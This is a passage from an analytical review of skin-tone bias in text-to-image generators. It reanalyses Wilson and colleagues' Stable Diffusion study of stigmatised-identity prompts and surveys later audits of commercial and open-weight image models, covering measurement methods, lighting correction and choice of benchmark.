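They would also need to measure the skin tone of the people in the training images. Annotators have done this on a small scale. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) reports skin-colour labels for 28,315 people in COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. The two most common labels were Fitzpatrick types II (31.5 per cent) and I (15.4 per cent). Labelling 200 million people by hand is not feasible, and automatic labelling is much less reliable for skin tone than for gender. When Esposito and colleagues compared BLIP-2's labels with human labels, its skin-tone labels were often wrong, but its gender labels matched for 99.9 per cent of the same images.

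An automatic pixel measurement, such as the one Mucher and colleagues applied to generated faces, could handle the number of people in LAION, but many of them appear too small for it. About two-thirds of the boxes that Girrbach and colleagues detected cover less than a fifth of an image only 256 pixels wide. If such a box contains a whole body, the face may occupy a few hundred pixels. Larger copies of the images would help where the original links still work.

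Lighting also makes skin tone difficult to measure. *DALL-Eval* (2022) compared several automatic methods with human judgements of skin tone on 78 images from Stable Diffusion. The most accurate method cropped the face closely and corrected for lighting when estimating skin colour. However, comparing training data with outputs requires only apparent colour, so researchers could skip that correction if they used the same method for both.

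The analysis of race failed because it had too few examples, a shortage that measuring skin lightness (L*) directly would ease. If 7 per cent of the people pictured with a certain word are Black, 100 captions yield about seven Black people, and the 95 per cent margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 2,500 captions. L* provides a measurement for every person whose skin is visible. If it varies as much as in CelebAMask-HQ, where the standard deviation is about 11, the average over 100 people has a margin of error of about 2 L* units.

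The formula for amplification would have to change too, because skin tone has no equivalent of an even split between women and men. A reasonable replacement would compare the average and spread of L* in the model's output with those in the matching training pictures. Suppose the training pictures with captions most like "a photo of a person" had an average L* of 62 and a standard deviation of 11, while the model's output had an average of 66 and a standard deviation of 6. The model would then have made skin tones lighter and less varied, and neither result would depend on the cutoff between light and dark.

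There may be too little data for prompts that name a stigmatised identity. Girrbach and colleagues required at least 100 captions per word, and nobody has reported how many of the 93 identities would reach that number if only pictures with a visible face were counted. Captions that mention psoriasis, for example, may well accompany close-ups of a rash instead of portraits. Even with enough pictures, the analysis of Stable Diffusion v1.5 would have to leave out CLIP's training corpus, because it has not been released.

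## Stable Diffusion's skin tones with and without a stigmatised identity in the prompt

Wilson and colleagues compared images that Stable Diffusion v1.5, v2.1 and XL generated with and without a stigmatised identity in the prompt. This comparison does not require knowing what a model learned about the identity. They wrote one prompt for each of the 93 identities and one "No Stigma" prompt, "a full color, front-facing photo of a person, neutral background, daylight". They generated 50 images per prompt with each version's default settings, for a total of 14,100, and measured the apparent skin colour in each image.

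### The four experiments

The first experiment tracked average skin tone in the images of people with stigmatised identities. Average lightness (L*) fell from 66.49 in v1.5 to 59.56 in v2.1 and 57.49 in XL, while the hue angle (h*) rose from 41.71° to 44.32° and 51.62°. Skin became 13.53 per cent darker and 23.76 per cent less red between v1.5 and XL, although the average was still on the red side of the 55° threshold. Wilson and colleagues see both changes as moves towards skin tones that attract more discrimination, relying for hue on research by Branigan and colleagues that associates yellower skin with discrimination.

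The second experiment measured the spread of skin tones, which narrowed only in the last version, XL. From v2.1 to XL, the standard deviation of L* fell from 11.09 to 8.16 and that of h* from 13.75 to 7.33.

In the third, they calculated the colour difference (ΔE) between each image and the average colour for its prompt. The share of stigmatised-identity images with a ΔE below 5 was 31.49 per cent in v1.5 and 29.91 per cent in v2.1, and more than doubled to 66.89 per cent in XL. They give the increases from v1.5 and v2.1 to XL as 37.40 and 38.98 per cent, but subtraction gives 35.40 and 36.98 percentage points.

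The fourth concerned the seven racial and ethnic identities, whose average L* fell from 62.23 in v1.5 to 48.94 in XL, or by 21.36 per cent. For the Black/African American prompt, it fell from 45.88 in v2.1 to 32.68 in XL. In their introduction, Wilson and colleagues present the 21.36 per cent as a result for stigmatised identities in general, but it applies only to these seven.

### What happened to the unmarked prompt

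To find out whether stigma affected skin tone, we need to compare these results with the "No Stigma" images from the same version. Wilson and colleagues publish the averages for each group of identities, so it is also possible to recalculate the overall average without the ethnicity prompts. For XL, the calculation is:

(93 × 57.40 − 7 × 48.94) / 86 ≈ 58.1

| Measure | Prompts | v1.5 | v2.1 | XL |
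|---|---|---|---|---|
| L* | Unmarked | 66.84 | 58.13 | 58.29 |
| L* | All 93 identities | 66.60 | 59.45 | 57.40 |
| L* | 86 identities, without ethnicity | 66.95 | 59.83 | 58.08 |
| h* | Unmarked | 48.09° | 47.00° | 54.95° |
| h* | All 93 identities | 41.68° | 44.65° | 51.60° |
| h* | 86 identities, without ethnicity | 41.42° | 44.28° | 51.34° |
| ΔE | Unmarked | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |
| ΔE | All 93 identities | 8.17 | 8.37 | 4.56 |
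| ΔE | 86 identities, without ethnicity | 8.26 | 8.41 | 4.52 |

Images from the unmarked prompt, which names no stigmatised identity, darkened by 12.8 per cent between v1.5 and XL, nearly as much as the other images. On the L* lightness scale, stigmatised people were 0.24 points darker than unmarked people in v1.5, 1.32 points lighter in v2.1 and 0.89 points darker in XL. If L* varies as much within the unmarked prompt as across all the XL images, the average of that prompt's 50 images has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, and the margins for the older versions are about 3. None of the three differences is distinguishable from chance. Without the ethnicity prompts, the difference in XL shrinks to 0.2 points.

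Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the unmarked images darkened too, but still interpret the trend as a growing association between stigmatised identities and skin tones that face discrimination. A growing association would require the stigmatised images to darken more than the unmarked ones. On average they did so by only 0.65 points, and about half of that difference comes from the ethnicity prompts.

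The unmarked average fell by 8.7 points between v1.5 and v2.1 and then hardly changed. The developers trained both versions on parts of LAION-5B, so the source corpus alone is not enough to predict a model's skin tones. The data may still have contributed to the drop, because the developers filtered it differently for the two versions, but they also used different text encoders.

All three versions of Stable Diffusion gave stigmatised people redder skin than unmarked people, and in v1.5 and XL the difference is larger than chance would readily explain. But if yellower skin attracts more discrimination, the stigma argument predicts the opposite difference. Some of the redness may come from symptoms, since a model asked for a person with psoriasis might well draw inflamed skin. In XL, prompts about drug use produced the reddest skin, with an average h* of 44.75°.

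Between v1.5 and XL, the variety of skin tones, measured by average ΔE, fell by 40 per cent in images prompted without a stigmatised identity and by 44 per cent in images prompted with one. The remaining difference between the two averages in XL is 0.23, which is too small to mean much with only 50 images in the first group.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that, in most cases across the three Stable Diffusion models, people with stigmatised identities have darker, redder and more uniform skin tones than people without. They sort the identities into 12 groups and compare each group with a prompt that mentions no stigmatised identity, which makes 36 comparisons across the three models. The stigmatised group is redder in 31 of these, darker in 14 and more uniform in 17. The group averages therefore support the claim about redness but not the other two.

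### A few prompts with large effects

Averaging over 93 identities can hide strong effects of particular words. The lightness figures for the separate groups look very different from one another, especially in XL:

| Group (number of prompts) | v1.5 | v2.1 | XL | XL, compared with unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education (1) | 70.33 | 60.15 | 63.32 | +5.03 |
| Sexuality (3) | 68.56 | 65.10 | 61.57 | +3.28 |
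| Disability (11) | 69.73 | 62.00 | 61.01 | +2.72 |
| Profession (3) | 67.45 | 56.04 | 59.60 | +1.31 |
| Physical traits (12) | 68.55 | 60.96 | 59.54 | +1.25 |
| Disease (20) | 66.54 | 59.37 | 59.05 | +0.76 |
| Mental illness (6) | 68.84 | 62.02 | 58.57 | +0.28 |
| Drug use (5) | 66.86 | 61.88 | 57.54 | −0.75 |
| Religion (4) | 66.64 | 60.51 | 55.46 | −2.83 |
| Other (20) | 64.21 | 57.23 | 55.14 | −3.15 |
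| Ethnicity (7) | 62.23 | 54.76 | 48.94 | −9.35 |
| Socioeconomic status (1) | 61.22 | 52.93 | 38.06 | −20.23 |

In XL, seven of the 12 groups, covering 56 of the 93 identities, have lighter skin than the unmarked prompt. The largest difference in the table is for "working class or poor", the only prompt in the socioeconomic group. Its average L* fell by 14.87 points between v2.1 and XL, more than the 13.20-point fall for the Black/African American prompt. This contradicts Wilson and colleagues' claim that darkening on that scale is unique to the Black/African American identity. They attribute that darkening to stereotyping, and the fall for the "working class or poor" prompt may well have a related cause.

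Other evidence supports the result for poverty. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, made 10,000 Stable Diffusion XL images for each of eight attributes and ran a race classifier on them. The classifier labelled most of the people in the images for "poor" and "criminal" as Black, and labelled nobody in the images for "terrorist" as White. Most people in the images for "beautiful", "intelligent" and "winner" were classified as White. "Criminal" resembles several identities in the "Other" group, which includes a criminal record, gang membership and drug dealing but also divorce and polyamory. The modest average for that group may therefore include some prompts that produced much darker skin tones.

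We can estimate how far the kind of identity in the prompt determines skin tone. Of all the variation in L* among a model's images, the share that lies between the 12 groups is:

share = Σ n(L_g − L̄)² / (93 × s²)

Here n is the number of prompts in a group, L_g is the group's average, L̄ is the average for all 93 identities and s is the standard deviation across all the images. The share is about 4 per cent in v1.5, 5 per cent in v2.1 and 22 per cent in XL. Almost two-thirds of the XL figure comes from the seven ethnicity prompts and the poverty prompt. The true influence of the prompts must be larger, because the calculation ignores differences between prompts in the same group.

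Skin tones thus depend on the prompt's wording much more in XL than in earlier versions. This supports a narrower form of the argument in *Bias Amplification*, in which a few words became much more strongly associated with dark skin, while the skin tones for most of the 93 identities did not move away from those for the prompt without a stigmatised identity.

The newer images of Black people are also extremely dark in absolute terms. XL's average of 32.68 is close to the bottom of the range of about 30 to 70 that Cook and colleagues measured on volunteers' skin. Colour in a picture isn't directly comparable with a colorimeter reading, but Black people's skin tones vary widely, and an average so near the dark end suggests that the images leave out most of that variation.

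### Multiracial people and hypodescent

Hypodescent is the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to whichever of their groups has the lower status. Under the "one-drop rule" in the United States, for example, any Black ancestry made a person Black. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan had earlier reported evidence of hypodescent in CLIP. Wilson and colleagues claim the first empirical evidence of it in the output of text-to-image models. They point out that v2.1 and XL gave multiracial people dark skin, with an average L* of 60 or below, even though most multiracial people in the United States identify as White and another race.

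The unmarked prompt also averages below the threshold of 60, at 58.13 in v2.1 and 58.29 in XL, but this does not show that the models assign "a person" to a lower-status group. The threshold separates light from dark skin to describe a dataset, and it has no particular connection with mixed ancestry.

Testing for hypodescent requires comparing the multiracial images with images of people from each parent group. The study has no White images because White is not among its 93 identities. If, for example, XL gave White people an average L* of 66, the midpoint between that and its average for Black people would be 49.3. A multiracial average of 55 would then count as dark but be closer to the White average than the Black one. The models may show a visual form of hypodescent, but researchers cannot distinguish it from the general darkening of the newer versions using the published comparison.

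### How much less varied the images became

The finding that XL makes people look more alike is the most robust in the study, because it appears in L*, h* and ΔE, with or without a stigmatised identity in the prompt. The claim that XL makes stigmatised people look more alike than others has much weaker support.

Wilson and colleagues say in their abstract that XL depicts 60.29 per cent of stigmatised identities as less diverse than non-stigmatised ones, but in the body of the paper that figure is for v2.1, and XL's is 64.82 per cent. Both are percentages of images rather than identities, since no whole number of identities out of 93 gives either figure. The error understates their result for XL, but correcting it doesn't solve a more serious problem with the comparison.

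The percentages appear to be the share of stigmatised-identity images whose ΔE is below the average for the unmarked images. Even if the two kinds of image were equally varied, this share could be well over half, because distances cannot be negative but can be very large, so a few unusual images pull the average up. For example, the invented distances 2, 3, 4, 5 and 16 have an average of 6, and four of the five are below it.

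For v1.5, for example, 60.48 per cent of stigmatised-identity images had a smaller ΔE than the unmarked average of 7.98, but their own average was 8.17, so they were slightly more varied overall. A fair comparison would also report the share of unmarked images that fall below their own average, which could easily be close to 60 per cent.

According to the abstract, Stable Diffusion also homogenises racial and ethnic identities more than other stigmatised identities or people with no stigmatised identity. This was true of the averages in v1.5 (ΔE of 7.18 for ethnicity prompts) and v2.1 (7.92). Wilson and colleagues report an exception in their results for XL, where the ethnicity average of 5.04 was higher than the unmarked average of 4.79 and the stigmatised average of 4.56. XL made images for each ethnic identity less varied than v1.5 had, but it reduced variation even more for most other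 prompts.

AlDahoul and colleagues looked at whole faces and judged XL more harshly. They found that nearly all the Middle Eastern men it generated had beards and brown skin and wore traditional clothes. Beards and clothing can make people look interchangeable even if their skin tones vary, so ΔE measures only part of what most viewers would mean by homogenisation.

### Face datasets as a yardstick

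Wilson and colleagues also compare the generated images with three collections of real faces. CelebA here means CelebAMask-HQ.

| Source | Average L* | Average h* | Standard deviation of L* | Standard deviation of h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 66.50 | 41.78° | 10.94 | 13.54° |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 59.54 | 44.36° | 11.09 | 13.75° |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 57.50 | 51.65° | 8.16 | 7.33° |
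| Chicago Face Database | 61.50 | 58.11° | 10.06 | 5.38° |
| CelebA | 65.86 | 49.85° | 10.74 | 13.56° |
| FFHQ | 64.33 | 42.55° | 12.00 | 16.68° |

XL's spread in lightness is 18.89 per cent smaller than the Chicago Face Database's, 24 per cent smaller than CelebA's and 32.00 per cent smaller than FFHQ's. Its spread in hue is about half that of CelebA and FFHQ but 36.25 per cent larger than the Chicago Face Database's. The abstract reports a reduction of 18.89 to 56.06 per cent relative to the face datasets but omits this increase in hue spread.

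The averages for v1.5 are close to those of the web datasets, with lightness within a point of CelebA's and hue within a degree of FFHQ's. The documentation does not list these datasets as training data, so the similarity does not show that the model copied their skew. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from the research group that released the first versions, lists the English part of LAION-5B and subsets of it. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a model card for v2.1, also lists LAION-5B and its subsets. Some of the same photographs may well have reached LAION from the web, but they would have had little influence among billions of others.

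Podell, English and colleagues (2023) say in *SDXL* that they pretrained XL on an "internal dataset" but do not identify it, so even the model's general corpus is unknown. They warn that large datasets can introduce social and racial biases and that the model may exacerbate them, but they report no measurements of the people in their own dataset.

A model can resemble a dataset without having learned from it. FFHQ and LAION both draw on pictures that people chose to put online, and a shared preference for certain subjects, cameras and lighting could give them similar average skin tones. The comparison with face datasets is therefore a useful reference point, but it is no evidence that Stable Diffusion got its bias from them.

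The comparison also does not show amplification in the sense used here. XL's average skin tone is darker than all three, and yellower than the averages for CelebA and FFHQ. XL's outputs therefore depart from the usual skew towards light, reddish skin, but their range of tones is narrower.

They report that every difference between the generated and real faces is statistically significant. With thousands of images, however, even a difference as small as the 0.64 points of L* between v1.5 and CelebA can be significant. The size of a difference is more informative, but it depends partly on the 93 prompts. Seven of them name a race or ethnicity, none names White people, and a different list would have produced a different average.

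Lighting also makes the comparison uneven. CelebA and FFHQ contain portraits taken in all sorts of light, while every prompt asked for daylight and a neutral background. Similar lighting should produce a narrower range of apparent skin colours. The wording of the prompts alone can't explain XL's narrow range, because v1.5 and v2.1 received the same prompts and matched the spread of the web collections fairly closely. But Podell and colleagues report that XL follows prompts better than its predecessors. If it also produced daylight more consistently, some of the narrowing would come from more uniform lighting rather than less variation in the people's skin tones. XL's spread in hue is closer to that of the Chicago Face Database, a set of studio photographs, than to either web collection's.

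### Light, wording and the size of the unmarked sample

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that Stable Diffusion may give some identities different lighting or backgrounds despite the prompt. For example, it could plausibly draw a person who injects drugs in a gloomier setting than a person who has had a heart attack. In a test by Thong and colleagues, relighting a portrait changed L* by up to 6 points, so lighting could explain most of the group differences in XL. Only the ethnicity group and the poverty prompt differ from the unmarked prompt by more than 6 points.

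Lighting could also contribute to the darkening from version to version, as could training changes that affect how bright or dark a whole picture can be. Measuring the backgrounds would be one way to check. If the neutral backgrounds darkened as much as the skin did, the models had probably changed the exposure of the pictures rather than the skin tones of the people in them.

The study's most important limitation for the question of stigma is that it has only one unmarked prompt. All the comparisons between people with and without a stigmatised identity depend on the 50 images per version made with that prompt. Other wording, such as "a photo of a man", "a portrait of a woman" or "someone smiling at the camera", might give quite different averages. Several unmarked prompts would show how much skin tone varies with wording unrelated to stigma.

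AlDahoul and colleagues used a similar prompt, "a photo of a person", to generate a much larger sample of 10,000 XL images. Their classifier labelled 47 per cent of the people White, 33 per cent Black, 5 per cent Indian and 3 per cent Asian. Men made up 65 per cent. The group is far more mixed than the narrow range of tones in the 50 unmarked images would suggest.

The two results are hard to reconcile. If the average ΔE from the average colour is 4.79, L* can differ from its average by only about 5 or 6 points on average. If a third of the people in those images were Black, they could be only about 12 points darker, on average, than everyone else. Yet the images for the Black/African American prompt are almost 26 points darker than the unmarked ones. Either the longer prompt produced a less mixed group of people, or XL gives people much darker skin when the prompt specifies that they are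 Black than when it draws Black people unprompted. The first explanation would mean that the comparison depends heavily on wording, and the second would be a clear case of stereotyping. Classifying the people in the 50 images by perceived race could help show which explanation is right.

AlDahoul and colleagues also classified 88,714 images from LAION-5B and found that 63 per cent of the people were White, 16 points more than in XL's output, and that men and women were equally common. They conclude that the training data cannot fully explain XL's biases. The conclusion is reasonable but goes beyond the evidence, because they assume that XL was trained on LAION-5B, and they compare output from one short prompt with a general sample of images instead of images whose captions resemble the prompt. If the LAION sample does represent XL's training data, the model reduced the White share and increased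 the male share, so "amplification" would not describe both changes.

### Sparse data and model collapse

Wilson and colleagues offer two explanations for their results but test neither. The first is that training datasets contain few pictures of people with stigmatised identities. A model might then rely heavily on a few examples and reproduce the skin tones in them with little variation. This is plausible for rare phrases.

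The stigmatised images were slightly more varied than the unmarked ones in v1.5, about equally varied in v2.1, and only slightly less varied in XL. If scarcity of training pictures were the main cause, they should have been clearly less varied. Scarcity also cannot explain why the unmarked images lost 40 per cent of their variety, because "person" is a common word. A direct test would count the training pictures for each identity and check whether the rarer identities have a narrower range of tones. This is possible in principle for v1.5 and v2.1, but not for XL while its dataset is secret.

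Their other explanation is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of the original distribution. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot found this in the chains of image generators they trained. Wilson and colleagues suggest that XL's narrower range of tones may be an example, and that developers might preserve diversity by limiting synthetic or augmented training data.

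Podell and colleagues, who developed XL, do not describe training it on generated images. The technique that Wilson and colleagues call data augmentation gave the network each training picture's original size and the position of its crop, so that it could learn from small pictures without producing blurry ones. This let the developers keep the 39 per cent of the dataset that they would otherwise have discarded, which seems more likely to add variety than to remove it. Generated images could still have been among the undisclosed training data, so collapse remains possible.

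The spread of tones was about the same in v1.5 and v2.1 and then fell abruptly in XL, which does not look like a gradual collapse either. XL has a new autoencoder, a second text encoder, a denoising network three times as large and a new dataset, any of which could have narrowed the range. Wilson and colleagues suspect that adding parameters can make a model worse at generalising from rare examples. However, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the larger of two unconditional diffusion models trained on CelebA reproduced its data more faithfully than the smaller one.

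Testing which images people preferred did not prevent a loss of variety in skin tone. When Podell and colleagues asked people to pick their favourite image from four systems, participants chose the basic version of XL 36.93 per cent of the time, v1.5 7.91 per cent and v2.1 6.71 per cent. They chose a version of XL with an extra refinement stage the rest of the time. Participants judged individual images, and nobody can tell from a single portrait that a model gives almost everyone the same skin tone.

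### The case that the pattern is harmful

Wilson and colleagues welcome the move away from light skin as the default but argue that the newer images can still cause representational harm, which occurs when pictures erase or demean a group. Stigma and skin tone are independent of each other, but viewers may learn to connect them if a model repeatedly pairs a particular identity with a particular tone. People can sometimes protect themselves from a stigma by concealing it, but they cannot easily conceal their skin colour.

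This argument holds even if the images don't show stigmatised people as darker than unmarked people on average. Someone who asks XL for pictures of poor people, for a charity leaflet or a school lesson, will see mostly dark skin, whatever the model does with the other 92 identities. Uniform skin tones can also be harmful in themselves. If every picture of a person with a given illness shows nearly the same skin tone, patients with other tones may feel that the illness, or the advice about it, has nothing to do with them. Wilson and colleagues mention low self-esteem as a possible result, along with poorer treatment in education, healthcare and law enforcement. They cite an estimate that 10 million people use Stable Diffusion, so even a small effect on each viewer could add up.

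They did not show the images to anyone, so these effects are predictions, though some experimental evidence supports the general mechanism. In preregistered randomised trials, AlDahoul and colleagues found that seeing a racially and sexually inclusive set of generated faces reduced people's racial and gender biases, while seeing a non-inclusive set increased them. Labelling the images as AI-generated made no detectable difference. The trials varied the race and gender of the faces, but not skin tone within a race or its pairing with a stigma. In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2026) gathered responses from 133 crowdworkers and interviewed 14 people about harmful depictions in Stable Diffusion's output, because earlier research had relied mainly on computational measurements.

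## Audits of newer image generators with neutral and everyday prompts

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, compared Stable Diffusion v2.1's pictures of "a person" with its pictures of people from six continents, using CLIP to score their similarity. On average, the pictures of "a person" were most similar to those of people from Europe (0.71) and North America (0.68), and much less similar to those of people from Africa (0.43) and Asia (0.41). They were also more similar to pictures of men than of women. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, found that Stable Diffusion drew pale skin for "an attractive person" and dark skin for "a poor person". Neither study measured skin colour from pixels. Wilson and colleagues did so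 for v2.1's pictures of "a person" and found an average lightness slightly below 60, which counts as dark.

### What newer models draw for "a person"

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Roberto Balestri tested two commercial systems, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in January 2026. Each system made 400 photorealistic images for each of four neutral prompts, 3,200 images in total. An automatic classifier labelled 96.4 per cent of the people white (95.9 per cent for Gemini and 96.9 per cent for GPT). It labelled 38 people as Black in GPT's 1,600 images and none in Gemini's 1,600.

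The two systems differed much more in skin tone. The table gives the average on the Monk scale, where higher numbers are darker, and the share of people the classifier labelled women:

| Prompt | GPT, Monk average | Gemini, Monk average | GPT, women | Gemini, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 3.50 | 4.16 | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| a person | 3.52 | 5.14 | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| an individual | 3.85 | 4.46 | 8.0% | 89.8% |
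| someone | 3.42 | 4.49 | 72.5% | 99.5% |

For the prompt "a person", Gemini's average skin tone was 1.62 steps darker than GPT's. Of GPT's people, 94 per cent had one of the two lightest Fitzpatrick skin types, compared with 28 per cent of Gemini's. Most of Gemini's people were type III, and both systems produced almost no one with the two darkest types. But when the prompt was "a human being", 69 per cent of Gemini's people had one of the two lightest types. GPT clearly defaulted to light skin, while Gemini's default depended on the wording and could be closer to the middle of the scale, even though the classifier labelled nearly everyone white.

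Make-up may account for some of the gap. Balestri noticed that generated women often wore blush and other warm-toned make-up, which the software measured as skin, and Gemini generated far more women than GPT. But the effect seems small in GPT's results. Women made up 0.8 per cent of its images for "a human being" and 72.5 per cent for "someone", yet average skin tone was very slightly lighter for "someone".

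Open-weight models, which anyone can download, vary more in the race of the people they draw. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 portraits of "a person" from each of eight such models, four Western and four Chinese. A classifier labelled more than 80 per cent of the people drawn by each of Proteus, SANA and Kolors as White, and about 90 per cent of those drawn by Hunyuan, a Chinese model, as Asian. The average White share was 49 per cent. The Black share ranged from zero for SANA to 20.1 per cent for Qwen.

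A model's region of origin explained little of this, since models from the same region differed from one another far more than the Western average differed from the Chinese average. Writing the prompts in Chinese increased the share of White faces in three of the four Chinese models. Wei and colleagues counted faces by race but did not measure skin tone. Hunyuan generated mostly Asian faces, but these could still have light skin, because Kärkkäinen and Joo found that skin colour did not distinguish East Asian from White faces in FairFace.

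In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) tested OpenAI's later GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 with 25 prompts based on topics from university software courses. They made ten images per prompt with each model, and two annotators labelled the skin tones. Images of one person showed mostly light-skinned men, while images of groups were generally diverse. But the standard for a diverse group was low, since four light-skinned people and one dark-skinned person would meet it. The prompts also concerned software engineers, so the results cover one profession rather than neutral prompts such as "a person".

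### Correcting for coloured light

Generated portraits often have warm, cinematic lighting that makes skin look darker, so Balestri corrected the colours before measuring them. The software first increased local contrast in each image's lightness channel, to reduce the effect of uneven lighting, and blended the result equally with the original. It then removed any overall colour cast by treating the brightest background pixels as white and adjusting the red, green and blue values of the whole image to match.

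If those pixels have red, green and blue values of 250, 240 and 200 (a yellowish white), multiplying all the green values by 250/240 and all the blue values by 250/200 makes the pixels neutral. The same adjustment changes a skin colour of 200, 150 and 110 to 200, 156 and 138, which is lighter and less yellow. The software then sorted the corrected skin pixels into four groups of similar colour. It averaged enough of the largest groups to cover at least 36 per cent of the skin and matched the result to the nearest colour on each scale.

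The method works only if the brightest part of the background is white. If the wall behind the person is cream, the correction will make the skin too pale. Researchers cannot check the result against the person's actual skin, as they could with a photograph, because the person in a generated image is not real. The corrected values are also not comparable with the apparent skin colours that Thong and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues measured.

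### How dark skin appears when it does appear

Mucher and colleagues audited three models with prompts closer to everyday use: Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, and Flux Schnell from the German company Black Forest Labs. They wrote 150 prompts, each naming an occupation, a place or a surname, and generated 100 portraits per prompt with each model. The prompts do not mention race, but a surname such as Chen suggests it, so the set is not fully neutral about race.

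Imagen produced the lightest and most uniform skin tones. Only 172 of its images, or about 1 per cent, showed someone whom the classifier labelled Black, even though the team had chosen jobs, places and surnames in which each racial group was well represented. People whom the classifier labelled Asian or Hispanic also had lighter skin in Imagen's images than in the other models' images. Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced the darkest skin on average and the widest range of tones.

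Among people classified as Black, average lightness (L*) was 31.5 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, 48.0 in Flux and 50.1 in Imagen. The gap of more than 16 points between Stable Diffusion and the other two is about two steps on the Monk scale. The same classifier labelled all three sets, so labelling differences are unlikely to explain the gap. Stable Diffusion's average is close to the very low average Wilson and colleagues measured for XL's Black/African American prompt. A model can therefore produce a wide range of skin tones overall and still depict Black people with unusually dark skin.

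Darker faces also looked more alike. Mucher and colleagues used a face-recognition network to convert each face into a vector, then calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In Imagen's images, the average similarity was 0.405 among faces with an L* below 40 and 0.183 among those between 40 and 55. The first figure comes from only 40 images. In Flux's images, similarity fell less steeply, from 0.342 among the darkest faces to 0.251 among the lightest.

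Some of the measured similarity may come from the network itself. In tests, face-recognition systems have produced false matches much more often for some demographic groups than for others, so the network may also give high similarity scores to real photographs of different dark-skinned people. Measuring real photographs with the same network would show how much of the similarity comes from the generator.

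*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) scored the attractiveness of faces from 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. The main scoring software rated generated White faces 0.61 standard deviations more attractive than generated Black faces. The gap was only 0.23 among photographs, so the software's own bias could not account for all of the gap between generated faces.

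### Prompts that mention income

In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT-5 Image-mini and xAI's Grok-2 Image for identity-card portraits of people in 210 occupations. For each occupation, they described the person first as "from a high income family" and then as "from a low income family". They obtained 2,515 usable images and used GPT-5 mini, a multimodal model, to rate each person's skin on the Monk scale.

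| Generator | High income, Monk average | Low income, Monk average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5 Image-mini | 3.52 | 5.13 |
| Grok-2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 |

Across the three generators, 96.4 per cent of the people from high-income families had skin in the lighter half of the scale, compared with 69.4 per cent of those from low-income families. A stricter prompt specifying a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up reduced the difference only slightly, and the reduction could be due to chance.

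GPT-5 mini was a reasonable choice of rater. It placed photographs with known Monk labels in the correct third of the scale 81 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the average human volunteer. But the generated portraits also showed clothing and other signs of wealth, which may have influenced its ratings. Masking everything except the skin would test this.

Earlier studies also found that image generators associate poverty with dark skin. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) reported in *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* that Stable Diffusion produced darker skin tones even when prompted for "a white poor person". Wilson and colleagues found the same association in Stable Diffusion XL. The newer result shows that it also exists in commercial systems from three other companies.

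Maurya and colleagues show that stated income affects skin tone, but they did not include a prompt that left income out, so their study cannot show whether the high-income cue, the low-income cue, or both are responsible. If portraits generated without an income cue were as light as the high-income ones, these systems would be depicting an ordinary worker as well-off and light-skinned. If they fell halfway between the high-income and low-income portraits, both cues would be shifting skin tone.

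Mucher and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between an occupation's median earnings and skin lightness, but they looked only at Flux images of people whom the classifier labelled Black. Their result is compatible with that of the income experiment, which covered people of all races and stated the income explicitly.

The audits also differ on which company's models produce lighter skin. The people Gemini generated had darker skin than GPT's for all four of Balestri's neutral prompts, but lighter skin than GPT's at both income levels in the later study. The two studies used different OpenAI models, prompt wording and measurement methods, and only one corrected the colours. Any of these differences could have reversed the order, so a ranking of vendors from one audit may not hold generally.

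### Which benchmark makes a result a bias

Calling any of these results biased requires saying what an unbiased result would be. In the early Stable Diffusion audit, Bianchi and colleagues reported that a classifier labelled 99 per cent of generated software developers white, compared with 56 per cent of actual software developers in the United States. A new model that generated 56 per cent white developers would match the American workforce. But that figure is about five times the white share of the world population, which Wei and colleagues put at around 11 per cent, and more than twice the 25 per cent each group would get if four racial groups had equal shares.

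Mucher and colleagues used the US Census as their benchmark and measured the total variation distance between each model's racial mix and the census figures for the prompt:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is the share of racial group x in the images and Q(x) is its share in the census. If the census shares are 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent and the model's are 80, 5, 5 and 10, the differences add up to 40 points and the distance is half of that, 0.20. A fifth of the images would have to show someone of a different race to match the census. Even a model that drew people at random in the census proportions would score about 0.06 with 100 images.

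The average distance from the census was 0.310 for Flux, 0.312 for Imagen and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Stable Diffusion was the furthest even though its skin tones were the most varied. Relative to the census, all three models generated too few Black people. Flux and Imagen generated too many White people, while Stable Diffusion generated too few White people and often too many Asian people. Stable Diffusion's racial mix was closer to that of the world population, so its distance from a global benchmark would have been smaller.

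The choice between a regional and a global benchmark matters just as much for the prompt "a person". Hunyuan's output is about 90 per cent Asian, which resembles the population of China but not that of the world. Wei and colleagues likewise found that the White majorities produced by some Western models looked much less excessive when compared with American and European populations than with the world population. Their world figures are rough because they assigned most countries to a single racial group.

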